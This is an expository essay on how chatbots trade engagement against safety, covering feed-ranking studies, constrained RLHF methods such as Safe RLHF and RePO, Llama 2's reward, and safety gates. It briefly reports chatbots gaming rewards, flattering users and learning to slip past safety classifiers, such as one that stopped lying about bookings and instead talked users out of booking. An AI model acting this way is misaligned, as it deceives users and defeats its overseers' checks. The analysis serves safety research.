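The obvious alternative to a weighted score is to show the newest posts first, but people tend to use such a feed less. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote a Facebook employee who wrote in 2018 that usage "immediately drops" wherever the company turns ranking off. The employee also thought ranking had made friendships on Facebook worse. Because ranking hides posts from people who don't interest you, adding a friend has no downside and means less.

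Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds without the company's help. In February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its ranking weights, they recruited about 800 users. A browser extension collected the top tweets from each user's algorithmic feed and the latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The participants then answered questions about both sets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

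Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set. For hostility towards the other political side, the figures were 46% and 38%. Readers also said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side. These differences are moderate, and the algorithm strengthened an existing tendency, since more than half of the political tweets in the chronological set were also angry.

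Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones. The overall preference suggests that ranking by engagement has some use, but the political result counts against the view that engagement simply reveals what people want. The study compared tweets that the same person could have seen at the same moment, which rules out many other explanations for the difference. This design can't show how months of reading either feed would affect someone's opinions.

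The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed for each participant from the tweets the person had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it favoured tweets from the reader's own political side. People seem to mind hostility more when it is aimed at them, so a feed built on their stated preferences removes attacks from opponents more readily than attacks on opponents, and is calmer partly because it is more one-sided.

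### Adding surveys and quality ratings

A company can put both engagement and stated preferences in its score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what researchers and people from the industry knew about doing so. It came out of a day-long workshop and sets out 20 propositions, with the best evidence the group could find for each. The signals it discusses include users' survey answers about particular posts, ratings of a post's quality, and controls that let people say what they want to see.

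They accept that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than an unranked feed does, which explains why platforms use it. They also argue that engagement and quality often conflict, but that adding quality signals can improve retention in the long run. If so, even a company that cares only about its number of users has a reason to consider more than clicks. Much of the evidence comes from experiments inside companies, which outsiders can't check, and companies are probably more willing to discuss changes that benefited both them and their users.

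Survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, so a platform has to train a model on the few posts that people rated and use it to predict answers for the rest. This reduces the survey's influence, because predictions stay close to the average when the model has little information about the answer. Suppose real answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with them. The best linear predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To give the survey its intended influence, the designers would have to multiply its weight by more than three, which would also magnify the model's errors.

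Facebook had tried something similar. The documents that Cameron and colleagues published include the announcement of an experiment that favoured political posts likely to be worth people's time, and another document on the trade-offs between that measure and demoting harmful posts.

### From feeds to chatbots

When a chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one with the best predicted reaction, it ranks them much as Facebook ranks posts, except that the user sees only the top-ranked one. A chatbot company could therefore easily repeat Facebook's mistake with the angry emoji by using any ambiguous signal, such as conversation length. A rule like Facebook's on MSI trade-offs could also do as much damage at a chatbot company if managers accepted a fix for flattery only when it left daily use unchanged.

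The biggest difference between a feed and a chatbot is where the content comes from. A feed can only show posts that somebody has written. When Facebook started rewarding anger, the immediate effect was that existing angry posts moved up. Publishers and political parties then had to notice the change, write angrier posts and see whether they worked, and some complained to Facebook along the way. Training a chatbot on a score directly changes the model that writes the replies, so no outside writers have to adapt, and none are there to complain as Peretti did in his email.

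A chatbot can also fit its reply to one person. A post written for ten thousand readers can flatter a political party or a generation, but a chatbot can use what a woman said last week to tell her that her sister was wrong about the inheritance. A feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write something new for each user and mood.

Asking users what they want would probably help less with chatbots than with social media. Milli and colleagues' participants recognised that they didn't want the hostile political tweets, the worst effect of engagement ranking, so their answers counted against those tweets. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic advice as better and trusted it more, so a survey could easily favour the same replies as thumbs-up ratings do.

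Chatbots are also harder to audit than social media feeds. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, and many of the posts are public. For a chatbot, the nearest comparison is perhaps the same model trained without the engagement signal, which usually only the company has. Most conversations are private, so only the user can report a bad reply. Measurements that are not part of the score therefore matter even more for chatbots, and a later section describes them.

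A chatbot company has an easier job in other ways. A feed can demote a cruel post but can't rewrite it, while a chatbot can discard a bad draft and write another. Training a chatbot to stop praising bad business plans also doesn't suppress anyone's speech. Facebook had to worry about whose speech it was suppressing, and Republican officials complained to it in 2018 about the effects of its ranking.

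## Constraining average safety with learned weights

Instead of choosing a weight for safety, developers can decide how safe the chatbot has to be and let training find the weight. The simplest requirement of this kind is an *average constraint*, which sets a minimum for the mean safety score over many conversations. Among the policies that meet the minimum, training looks for the one with the highest mean engagement:

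maximise mean E, subject to mean S ≥ τ

E and S are the engagement and safety scores of each reply, and τ is the threshold. A developer who cares more about helpfulness than engagement can replace E with a helpfulness score.

Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, the possible actions in each, the probability of each next situation, and a reward for every step. The aim is to maximize expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The constrained version has several reward functions, one that sets the objective and others that limit what policies can do (Szepesvári, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020). *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places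 these problems in a class of goals that no fixed per-step reward can express. The usual solution therefore uses a reward that changes during training.

### One training cycle

The standard method turns the constraint back into a term of the score, but with a weight that moves:

L = mean E + λ × (mean S − τ)

This expression is the *Lagrangian*, and λ, which can't be negative, is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. If mean safety is below the threshold, the bracket is negative, so λ grows and unsafe replies reduce L by more. If mean safety is above the threshold, λ shrinks and engagement counts for relatively more.

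Each cycle has two updates. The training program first samples replies, scores them, and makes those with a high E + λS more probable. It then averages the safety scores and sets

new λ = λ + η × (τ − mean S)

or zero if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier reacts.

In this example, the two invented conversations from earlier are equally common, and the threshold for average safety is 0.70. For the woman stopping her medication, reply A is a curt warning (engagement 0.30, safety 0.95), reply B is a warning with an offer of help (engagement 0.60, safety 0.80), and reply C congratulates her (engagement 0.95, safety 0.40). For the man who has barely slept, reply D advises him to sleep and ring a friend (engagement 0.10, safety 0.80), and reply F promises always to be there (engagement 0.80, safety 0.50). The designers want the chatbot to choose B and D.

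Suppose λ is 1.85, η is 4, and the policy always sends the reply with the highest E + λS. (Real training moves only slightly towards those replies in each cycle.) The woman gets B, which scores 2.08 to A's 2.06, and the man gets F. Mean safety is 0.65, which is 0.05 too low, so λ rises by 4 × 0.05 to 2.05. Now A narrowly beats B, and the man still gets F. Mean safety is 0.725, which is 0.025 more than necessary, so λ falls by 0.10 to 1.95.

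If η is zero, the multiplier stays constant and the method becomes an ordinary weighted sum. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points this out and argues for constraints wherever a requirement is not negotiable. Developers have long adjusted the weight of the KL penalty in a similar way. In a common form of RLHF, training raises the weight when the policy drifts beyond a target distance from the original model and lowers it when the policy is closer.

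### Holding each score at its proxy point

Constraints can also stop a score from going too high. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used them in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* to hold each component of a composite score at its proxy point, the value at which quality peaks.

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of dialogues between people. The composite score combined METEOR and an intent reward. METEOR measures how closely a line matches the one in the original dialogue, based on shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. To judge quality independently, the researchers averaged six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the original line and three of variety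 in wording.

The researchers first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The reward value at each peak is a proxy point. But the two rewards are correlated, so training on METEOR also changes the intent score, and the proxy point for METEOR depends on the intent scores in that run. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores for different combinations of the two rewards. The surface was highest at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the separate proxy points, and training towards them gave better results.

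The researchers then compared four ways of using these proxy points. All of them used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm.

| Method | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Fixed weights, with a penalty for missing either proxy point | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | High rewards, but neither above its proxy point | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, probably because training was unstable |
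| μ-PPO | Staying close to the original model, with each reward at least at its proxy point | Good, but the intent score drifted past its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the original model, with each reward exactly at its proxy point | Slightly the best at the end |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO also beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can become negative, so a reward that overshoots its proxy point turns into a penalty.

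The results depended on setting the thresholds correctly. When Moskovitz and colleagues set both thresholds 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they set both 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the results were again worse. So developers who use a constraint still need to know where a measurement stops working.

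ξ-PPO made the length of training less critical. A fixed weighting that works well for a certain number of steps may lead to overoptimisation if training continues. In runs three times as long as the 128,000 steps the settings were tuned for, ξ-PPO stayed more stable than ordinary PPO. This could be useful for a chatbot that a company keeps updating, since nobody has to guess when to stop training.

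Finding the proxy points took several full training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run. The program trained the model to one pair of thresholds, then used the evaluation score to choose the next pair. This saved a lot of computation and gave good results, though in one example the search settled on a peak that was not the highest. They caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair.

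Most companies would also use more than two components, and fitting a surface for ten would take far more data. No human judged the replies. The researchers say they chose the evaluation measure because both rewards overoptimised against it, not because it matched human preferences. The experiments show that the method can hold two scores near chosen values in a small model, and that this can help when those values are right, but not that people would prefer the resulting conversations.

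Another objection, from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, is that this approach keeps a model needlessly close to where it started. They argue that distance from the original model is a poor guide to where the reward model can be trusted, since a reply can be unlike the original model's usual output and still be easy to score. In their experiments, a reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of comparisons when replies used only wording that its training data supported, and on 58.1% when they didn't. The gap supports their argument, although they were promoting their own method.

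For a chatbot company, the most useful idea in Moskovitz's work may be a limit on engagement. If longer conversations stop being a good sign beyond twenty messages, training could aim for an average of twenty instead of as many as possible. A limit on the average still allows a few users to have very long conversations if most others have short ones.

### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of an average constraint for safety is *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University. They started with Alpaca-7B, a chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

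Annotators first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank highest for helpfulness and a refusal highest for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

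The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the safety data. The cost model gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Its training uses the usual comparisons between two replies but also penalizes it for putting a reply on the wrong side of zero, so zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful. An ordinary reward model's scores have no such boundary, so a threshold on them would be hard to interpret.

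Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average cost stay below a threshold. Their multiplier update is

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − threshold)

where α is a step size. In the third round, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the threshold was −3. An average cost of −1, safe on the whole but above the threshold, would therefore raise λ to about 1.08. The logarithm keeps λ above zero.

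The researchers ran the process three times. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and added those prompts to the training data. The first-round model, for example, refused to name an ideal murder weapon and then described several. By the end, the share of replies to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

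The model also became more helpful. Its Elo score, a rating based on human evaluators' choices between pairs of models, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer it to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. But Alpaca was a weak starting point, and new annotations and attack prompts also contributed to the improvement, so the gains can't all be attributed to the constraint.

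As a more direct test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on helpfulness minus ν times cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The models lost too much safety at the two lowest weights and too much helpfulness at the three highest. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and its instructions for rating helpfulness listed "User Engagement" as one of nine factors. An untested weight, such as 1.5 or 3, might have come closer to Safe RLHF.

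The experiments covered only single exchanges, and the 14 categories of harm did not include flattery or emotional dependence. In the later rounds, the cost model also misclassified about 15% of replies when sorting them into safe and unsafe. Training can keep this model's average score below the threshold while missing harms that the model doesn't detect. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the chatbot replies.

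### Does training settle down?

In the two-conversation example, λ never settles and keeps repeating the sequence 1.95, 2.15, 2.05. The woman gets B in one cycle out of three and A in the other two. Mean safety averaged over the cycles is exactly the required 0.70. But the company releases the version from the end of training, which has a mean safety of either 0.65 or 0.725.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address this gap in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They point out that the usual theory guarantees only that the average over training approaches the right answer, while the final model can oscillate or move away from it. Their simplest illustration is a game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player repeatedly changes their number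 by one tenth of the other's current number, the pair (x, y) slowly spirals away from the solution. After 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far away as at the start.

Their remedy is *optimistic* updating. Training predicts how the policy and the multiplier will change next, then uses that prediction to update them, which damps the circling. They prove that the final policy then converges to the best one, provided that some policy meets every constraint with a margin, rewards are bounded, and the original model gives every possible reply some probability. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each reply freely. For a real network, whose parameters affect many replies at once, they prove only that training ends near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations.

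Other work offers simpler remedies. Szepesvári recommends adjusting the multiplier faster than the policy and says most papers that use two speeds do the opposite. In a small simulation where the policy adjusted faster than the multiplier, the policy kept swinging between extremes. The two-conversation example has the same problem, because the policy changes completely before each adjustment of λ. Ramirez and colleagues use a controller that responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) averages the multiplier over training and uses the average to define the final policy.

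A developer also can't infer from convergence how the released model will behave on new conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a test with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a model averages 0.71 for safety on 400 test conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average has a standard error of 0.01, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the true mean is above about 0.694. With a threshold of 0.70, the model would pass on its average but fail this stricter test. Even with more conversations, such a test can't correct for a biased safety classifier.

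*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence rates for training on conversations with no fixed length, and notes that earlier methods had only experimental support. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the stricter requirement that every policy used in training meet the constraints, including those used only to collect feedback. This would matter a lot to a company that trains on live traffic, because real users talk to the intermediate versions.

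The theory has advanced faster than the tests on large models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked the convergence of a constrained method on Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, a hundredth as many as Alpaca-7B. OpenAI tested its rule-based rewards on models about the size of GPT-4, but kept the weights fixed after fitting them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes applying the constraint while the model generates text, which avoids having to train a large model. Results for average constraints on models as large as current commercial chatbots are hard to find, so it is uncertain how well the multiplier would behave at that size.

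### Is it only a weighted sum with another weight?

One objection to constraining average safety is that it only finds a weight. Once training ends, λ is fixed, and E + λS is a weighted sum with a safety weight of λ/(1 + λ). In the two-conversation example, suppose the chatbot must choose one fixed reply for each prompt. With a threshold of 0.70, the best choice is A and F, with a mean safety of 0.725 and a mean engagement of 0.55. A weighted sum selects the same replies at any safety weight between 0.67 and 0.70. The constraint also selects the wrong reply for both users, because the designers wanted B and D.

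This objection is right about the outcome, but choosing a threshold is different from choosing a weight. A weight sets how much engagement to trade for safety, and few people have a clear idea of what that rate should be, whereas a threshold is a level of safety that the developer can measure afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from another field, where developers wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters. With a fixed penalty, they needed seven full training runs to find a weight that gave about the right result, while a constrained method can do it in one.

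A threshold also still works after changes that make an old weight wrong. If the team replaces its engagement predictor with one whose scores are twice as large, the weighted sum with a safety weight of 0.68 now selects B and F, and mean safety drops to 0.65 even though nobody decided to lower it. With the constraint, A and F remain the best fixed replies, and the multiplier roughly doubles to compensate. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier similarly adjusted as the model itself changed. It fell once the model met its safety threshold, so training no longer sacrificed helpfulness for extra safety.

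Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a threshold has dropped from 0.90 to 0.85. This advantage depends on the company writing the threshold down and showing it to somebody who can object. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum may suit a soft preference better than a constraint.

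The most technical argument for a constraint is that it can reach solutions that no fixed weight can. Suppose a developer wants to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. But for any weight c, the weighted sum cos x + c·sin x is smallest at 0 or 90 degrees, so no weight gives 30.

Something similar happens with the two conversations. If the threshold is above 0.725 but no higher than 0.80, the best pair of fixed replies is B and D, which the designers wanted but no single weight selects. But a chatbot can also choose replies at random. With a threshold of 0.80, it can always send A to the woman and send the man D or F with equal probability. Mean safety is still 0.80, and mean engagement rises from 0.35 to 0.375, so the constraint no longer selects B and D once random choice is allowed.

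The sceptic is therefore largely right when training can set every probability freely, because the best constrained policy is then also one of the best policies for some fixed weight. Real networks don't have that freedom, and training may not find the best policy, which could explain the advantage that Safe RLHF found over fixed weights. But there is no reason to expect an average constraint to express a preference that a weighted sum can't, such as giving safety more weight when it is already low.

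### When the best policy is random

A fixed weight may not be enough to find the right policy, even when it makes that policy optimal. At a threshold of 0.70, the best random policy always sends F to the man, and sends A to the woman two thirds of the time and B one third. Mean safety is exactly 0.70, and mean engagement is 0.60, compared with 0.55 from always sending her A. The corresponding multiplier is 2, which gives A and B equal weighted sums, so maximising the sum doesn't determine how often to send each one. Always sending her B would also maximise the sum, but it would break the constraint.

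Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If your opponent plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well against them, including always playing rock. But only an even mix prevents the opponent from gaining by changing strategy. Similarly, a constrained policy has to work even when the multiplier can still change, which is why training adjusts both together instead of finding the final multiplier first and then optimising the policy for it.

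With a KL penalty, a small change in λ shifts the mix of replies gradually instead of switching it from all B to all A. Li, Ju and Shroff give the formula for the best policy with such a penalty. It multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(total/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Replies with nearly equal totals therefore keep similar shares relative to their original probabilities.

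A randomized policy may be unfair because two people with the same problem can get replies of different quality. Szepesvári notes that random decisions are also hard to explain or reproduce, so a company may prefer to avoid them. But the best policy without randomness can be much worse, and even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints can be computationally intractable.

### Whose safety enters the average

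An average constraint can also make the reply one user gets depend on what other people are talking about. If conversations like the sleepless man's make up 20% of the total instead of half, the best fixed replies at a threshold of 0.70 are B and F. The man gets the promise in both cases, but the woman now gets the offer of help she missed before, although nothing about her situation has changed.

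Rare disasters are a more serious problem. The chatbot in an earlier example scored 0.92 for safety in all but one conversation in a thousand, where it scored 0.05. Its average would easily meet a threshold of 0.90, so the multiplier would fall and training would put less weight on safety, even though one user in a thousand got a dangerous reply. One later method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs instead of only the mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

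Developers can also set separate thresholds for different kinds of conversation, each with its own multiplier. In the example, requiring a mean safety of 0.80 for medication and late-night conversations each selects B and D, even with random choice. The medication multiplier can be between about 0.88 and 2, but the late-night multiplier must be at least 2.33, so no single weight worked. Ramirez and colleagues cite research that applied fairness constraints to 100 subgroups, so a chatbot company could probably manage a few dozen kinds of conversation.

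The company would first have to classify each conversation. A user who writes that nobody understands him might be in a crisis or quoting a song, and if the classifier puts his conversation in the wrong group, it gets the wrong weight. Separate thresholds also help with rare harm only if the groups are narrow enough. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is dangerous overall. If the share is one in a hundred within a group, the group's mean safety score is still about 0.911 and the multiplier still falls. If it is one in ten, the mean is 0.833 and the multiplier rises.

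## Hard limits on individual replies

A constraint on average safety lets very safe replies to some users offset a dangerous reply to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. They give each reply a harm score, which they call its cost, and count zero or less as safe. In their two-prompt example, one reply scores −10 and the other +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though half its replies are unsafe. In one of their experiments, a model started with an average score below the threshold while nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer, since it already met the requirement.

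Designers can instead set a minimum safety score for every reply. In the two invented conversations used earlier, a minimum of 0.70 rules out the congratulations for the woman stopping her medication (C, safety 0.40) and the promise always to be there for the sleepless man (F, 0.50). The woman could still get the curt warning (A, 0.95) or the more engaging warning with an offer of help (B, 0.80), while the only reply left for the man is the advice to sleep and ring a friend (D, 0.80). Choosing the most engaging reply that passes selects B and D, as the designers wanted, whereas an average constraint with the same threshold selected A and F. Any minimum above 0.50 and up to 0.80 gives the same result.

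### Gates and lexicographic order

A *gate* applies the minimum each time the chatbot replies. The chatbot drafts several replies, a classifier scores them for safety, and the program discards those below the threshold before comparing the rest on engagement. Google's LaMDA worked roughly like this. A gate requires no retraining, and the company can change the threshold at any time. But sometimes every draft fails, and the program then has to generate more drafts or send a stock message. If 30% of drafts pass on a difficult prompt, four drafts will all fail about 24% of the time.

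A *lexicographic order* can deal with this because it also ranks the replies that fail. The strict version described earlier always prefers the safer reply, so it picks the curt warning. A more useful version puts every passing reply above every failing one, ranks passing replies by engagement E, and ranks failing replies by safety S. For a threshold τ, a simple score does this:

score = 1 + E if S ≥ τ, and S otherwise

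At a threshold of 0.70, B scores 1.60, A 1.30 and C 0.40, while D scores 1.10 and F 0.50. If the company raised the threshold to 0.85, both of the man's replies would fail, but D would still score higher than F, at 0.80 to 0.50.

If a developer uses this score as a training reward, it stops being a hard limit, because training averages it over many conversations. As with a weighted sum, a small gain everywhere can then outweigh rare harm. If an update replaces a passing reply scoring 1.30 with a failing one scoring 0.10 in one conversation in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.0012, which a slight rise in engagement elsewhere easily offsets. The score guarantees that passing replies rank above failing ones only when the program chooses between replies to the same prompt, so the guarantee doesn't hold when training or an A/B test chooses between versions of the model.

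### Penalising each violation in training

Peng and colleagues' own method, *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), stops safe replies from paying for unsafe ones during training. It replaces each reply's cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe reply counts as zero however safe it is. Apart from the usual KL penalty, training maximises

mean helpfulness − λ × mean of max(C, 0)

In the example with costs of −10 and +5, the mean violation is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the model is penalised even though it satisfies the average constraint. The shortfall formula used to select B and D in an earlier section has the same form.

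In practice, the program splits each batch of replies into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. It then raises λ in proportion to the mean violation, up to a cap. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues avoid a true multiplier because the theory behind it normally requires some policy that falls strictly below the constraint's limit. Here the limit is zero, and an average of violations can't be negative.

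They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, two methods that use average constraints. SACPO trains directly on preference comparisons. The table shows the share of replies that a cost model and GPT-4 each rated safe, and the change in a reward model's helpfulness score.

| Starting model | Method | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
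| | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

RePO gave the safest model in every comparison. The Llama results are better evidence because the researchers trained all three versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they compared RePO with models that other teams had published. The cost model's figures probably overstate RePO's safety, since RePO trained against that model. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe. Some of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from GPT-4 applying a stricter standard to a mostly different set of prompts, as its low figures for the untrained models show.

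So RePO reduces violations but doesn't rule them out. As long as λ is finite, a helpful enough reply can outweigh its own penalty. With λ at 2, a cost of 0.5 subtracts one point, and an extra 1.5 points of helpfulness would more than offset that.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately applies its safety requirement to the average cost. It argues that enforcing safety on every reply would mean optimising against the worst violation anywhere, which it calls "brittle". Its penalty, the positive part of the mean cost, is zero in the two-prompt example. This is a good objection to a literal guarantee for every possible reply, since one misjudged reply could then dominate training. The objection is weaker against RePO, which averages the violations.

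### Llama 2's combined reward

Meta built a limit into a training reward in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on a family of open models, describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Meta tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe replies, and on those prompts the reward was the safety score. On all other prompts it was the helpfulness score, unless the safety score was below 0.15. In that case, the safety score replaced it. (Meta also rescaled the result before training.)

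A reply to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. More helpfulness wouldn't raise the second reward. The formula isn't quite a lexicographic order, because a harmless, useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.10 passes the safety limit and still gets a lower reward than the unsafe reply. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.95 gets a higher reward than a careful answer with a safety score of 0.90.

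On Meta's safety test set, the paper reports a precision of 0.89 (the share of flagged replies that are unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags) at the 0.15 threshold. Only 11% of the flagged replies were safe, but the classifier missed 45% of the unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, a missed reply would have received its full helpfulness score.

The safety model's ratings matched annotators' preferences 94.3% of the time when annotators thought one of two replies was significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time, close to chance, when they saw almost no difference. A limit based on such a model would probably catch flagrant harm but be unreliable for replies near the boundary. Today's classifiers may well be better, but any limit will still block some acceptable replies and allow some harmful ones.

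### What a gate lets through

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are unsafe. Its gate blocks 90% of unsafe replies (its recall) and 2% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). It therefore blocks 900 unsafe replies and passes 100, but it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 safe replies. Only about 4% of the replies it blocks are unsafe.

This gate is still useful because it cuts the share of unsafe replies from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. Its precision is low because unsafe replies are rare. Llama 2's classifier had a precision of 0.89 on Meta's test set. If half the replies in that set were unsafe, the classifier's false alarm rate was about 7%, and its precision would drop below 1% with one unsafe reply in 1,000. A company therefore can't use the precision from a safety test to predict how many harmless replies it will block in its product.

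A stricter threshold stops more unsafe replies, but it blocks a growing number of safe replies for each one it stops. Suppose it raises recall to 99% and the false alarm rate to 10%. The gate would then pass only 10 unsafe replies but block 99,900 safe ones. For each additional unsafe reply stopped, it would block 888 more safe replies.

### Selecting for the classifier's mistakes

The figure of 100 missed replies assumes that nobody has selected the replies for anything else. Choosing the most engaging reply that passes can make the result much worse, even with an equally accurate classifier, because it can favour the drafts the classifier got wrong. Suppose that in some conversations, one draft in ten is harmful flattery, which always gets a higher engagement score than the other drafts. The gate catches 90% of the flattery and passes everything else, so one draft in a hundred is harmful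 flattery that passes. A chatbot that writes a single draft and replaces it if the gate rejects it will send harmful flattery about 1% of the time. If it chooses the most engaging of four drafts, it will do so 3.9% of the time, and with sixteen drafts 14.9%.

That calculation treats the classifier's errors as independent from draft to draft, but a classifier that misses one flattering reply to a user will probably miss the others too. Suppose it catches all the flattery in nine conversations out of ten and none in the tenth. With sixteen drafts, the overall rate of harmful replies is then lower, at 8.1%, but it is 81% in the conversations where the classifier catches nothing, and the gate does not protect those users.

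Training can make this worse because the policy can learn to write replies that get past the classifier. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, filtering stopped a chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Passing the classifier is only a proxy for safety, so Goodhart's law applies to the limit as well as the score.

A company can leave a margin for error by setting the threshold higher than it thinks necessary. This helps with slightly unsafe replies that score too high by chance. It helps much less with harms that the classifier doesn't detect.

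### The cost of refusals

False alarms don't fall evenly on users. If all 19,980 safe replies the gate blocked in the example came from the 5% of conversations that are about health, it would block about 40% of the safe replies in those conversations, such as answers to a nurse checking a dose, and none in the rest, such as help with planning a birthday party. Refusals can also be dangerous if they keep someone from hearing that she should call her doctor.

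The harm from a false alarm depends on what the user gets instead of the blocked draft. If the chatbot can replace it with another good one, the user only waits a moment longer. This works if the classifier blocked the draft because of its wording, but not if it blocks every draft on the subject. Generating more drafts also gives harmful replies more chances to get through.

Whoever sets the threshold for a hard limit decides how many safe replies to give up for each unsafe one blocked. Meta's engineers made this decision for Llama 2 when they accepted a recall of 55%. The limit only works if the people responsible for engagement can't change the threshold. If a product team A/B tests several thresholds and keeps the one with the best retention, it is trading safety for engagement again.

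### Limits set by law

Legislators have started to set some requirements that companies can't trade away for engagement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, even if referrals tend to end conversations.

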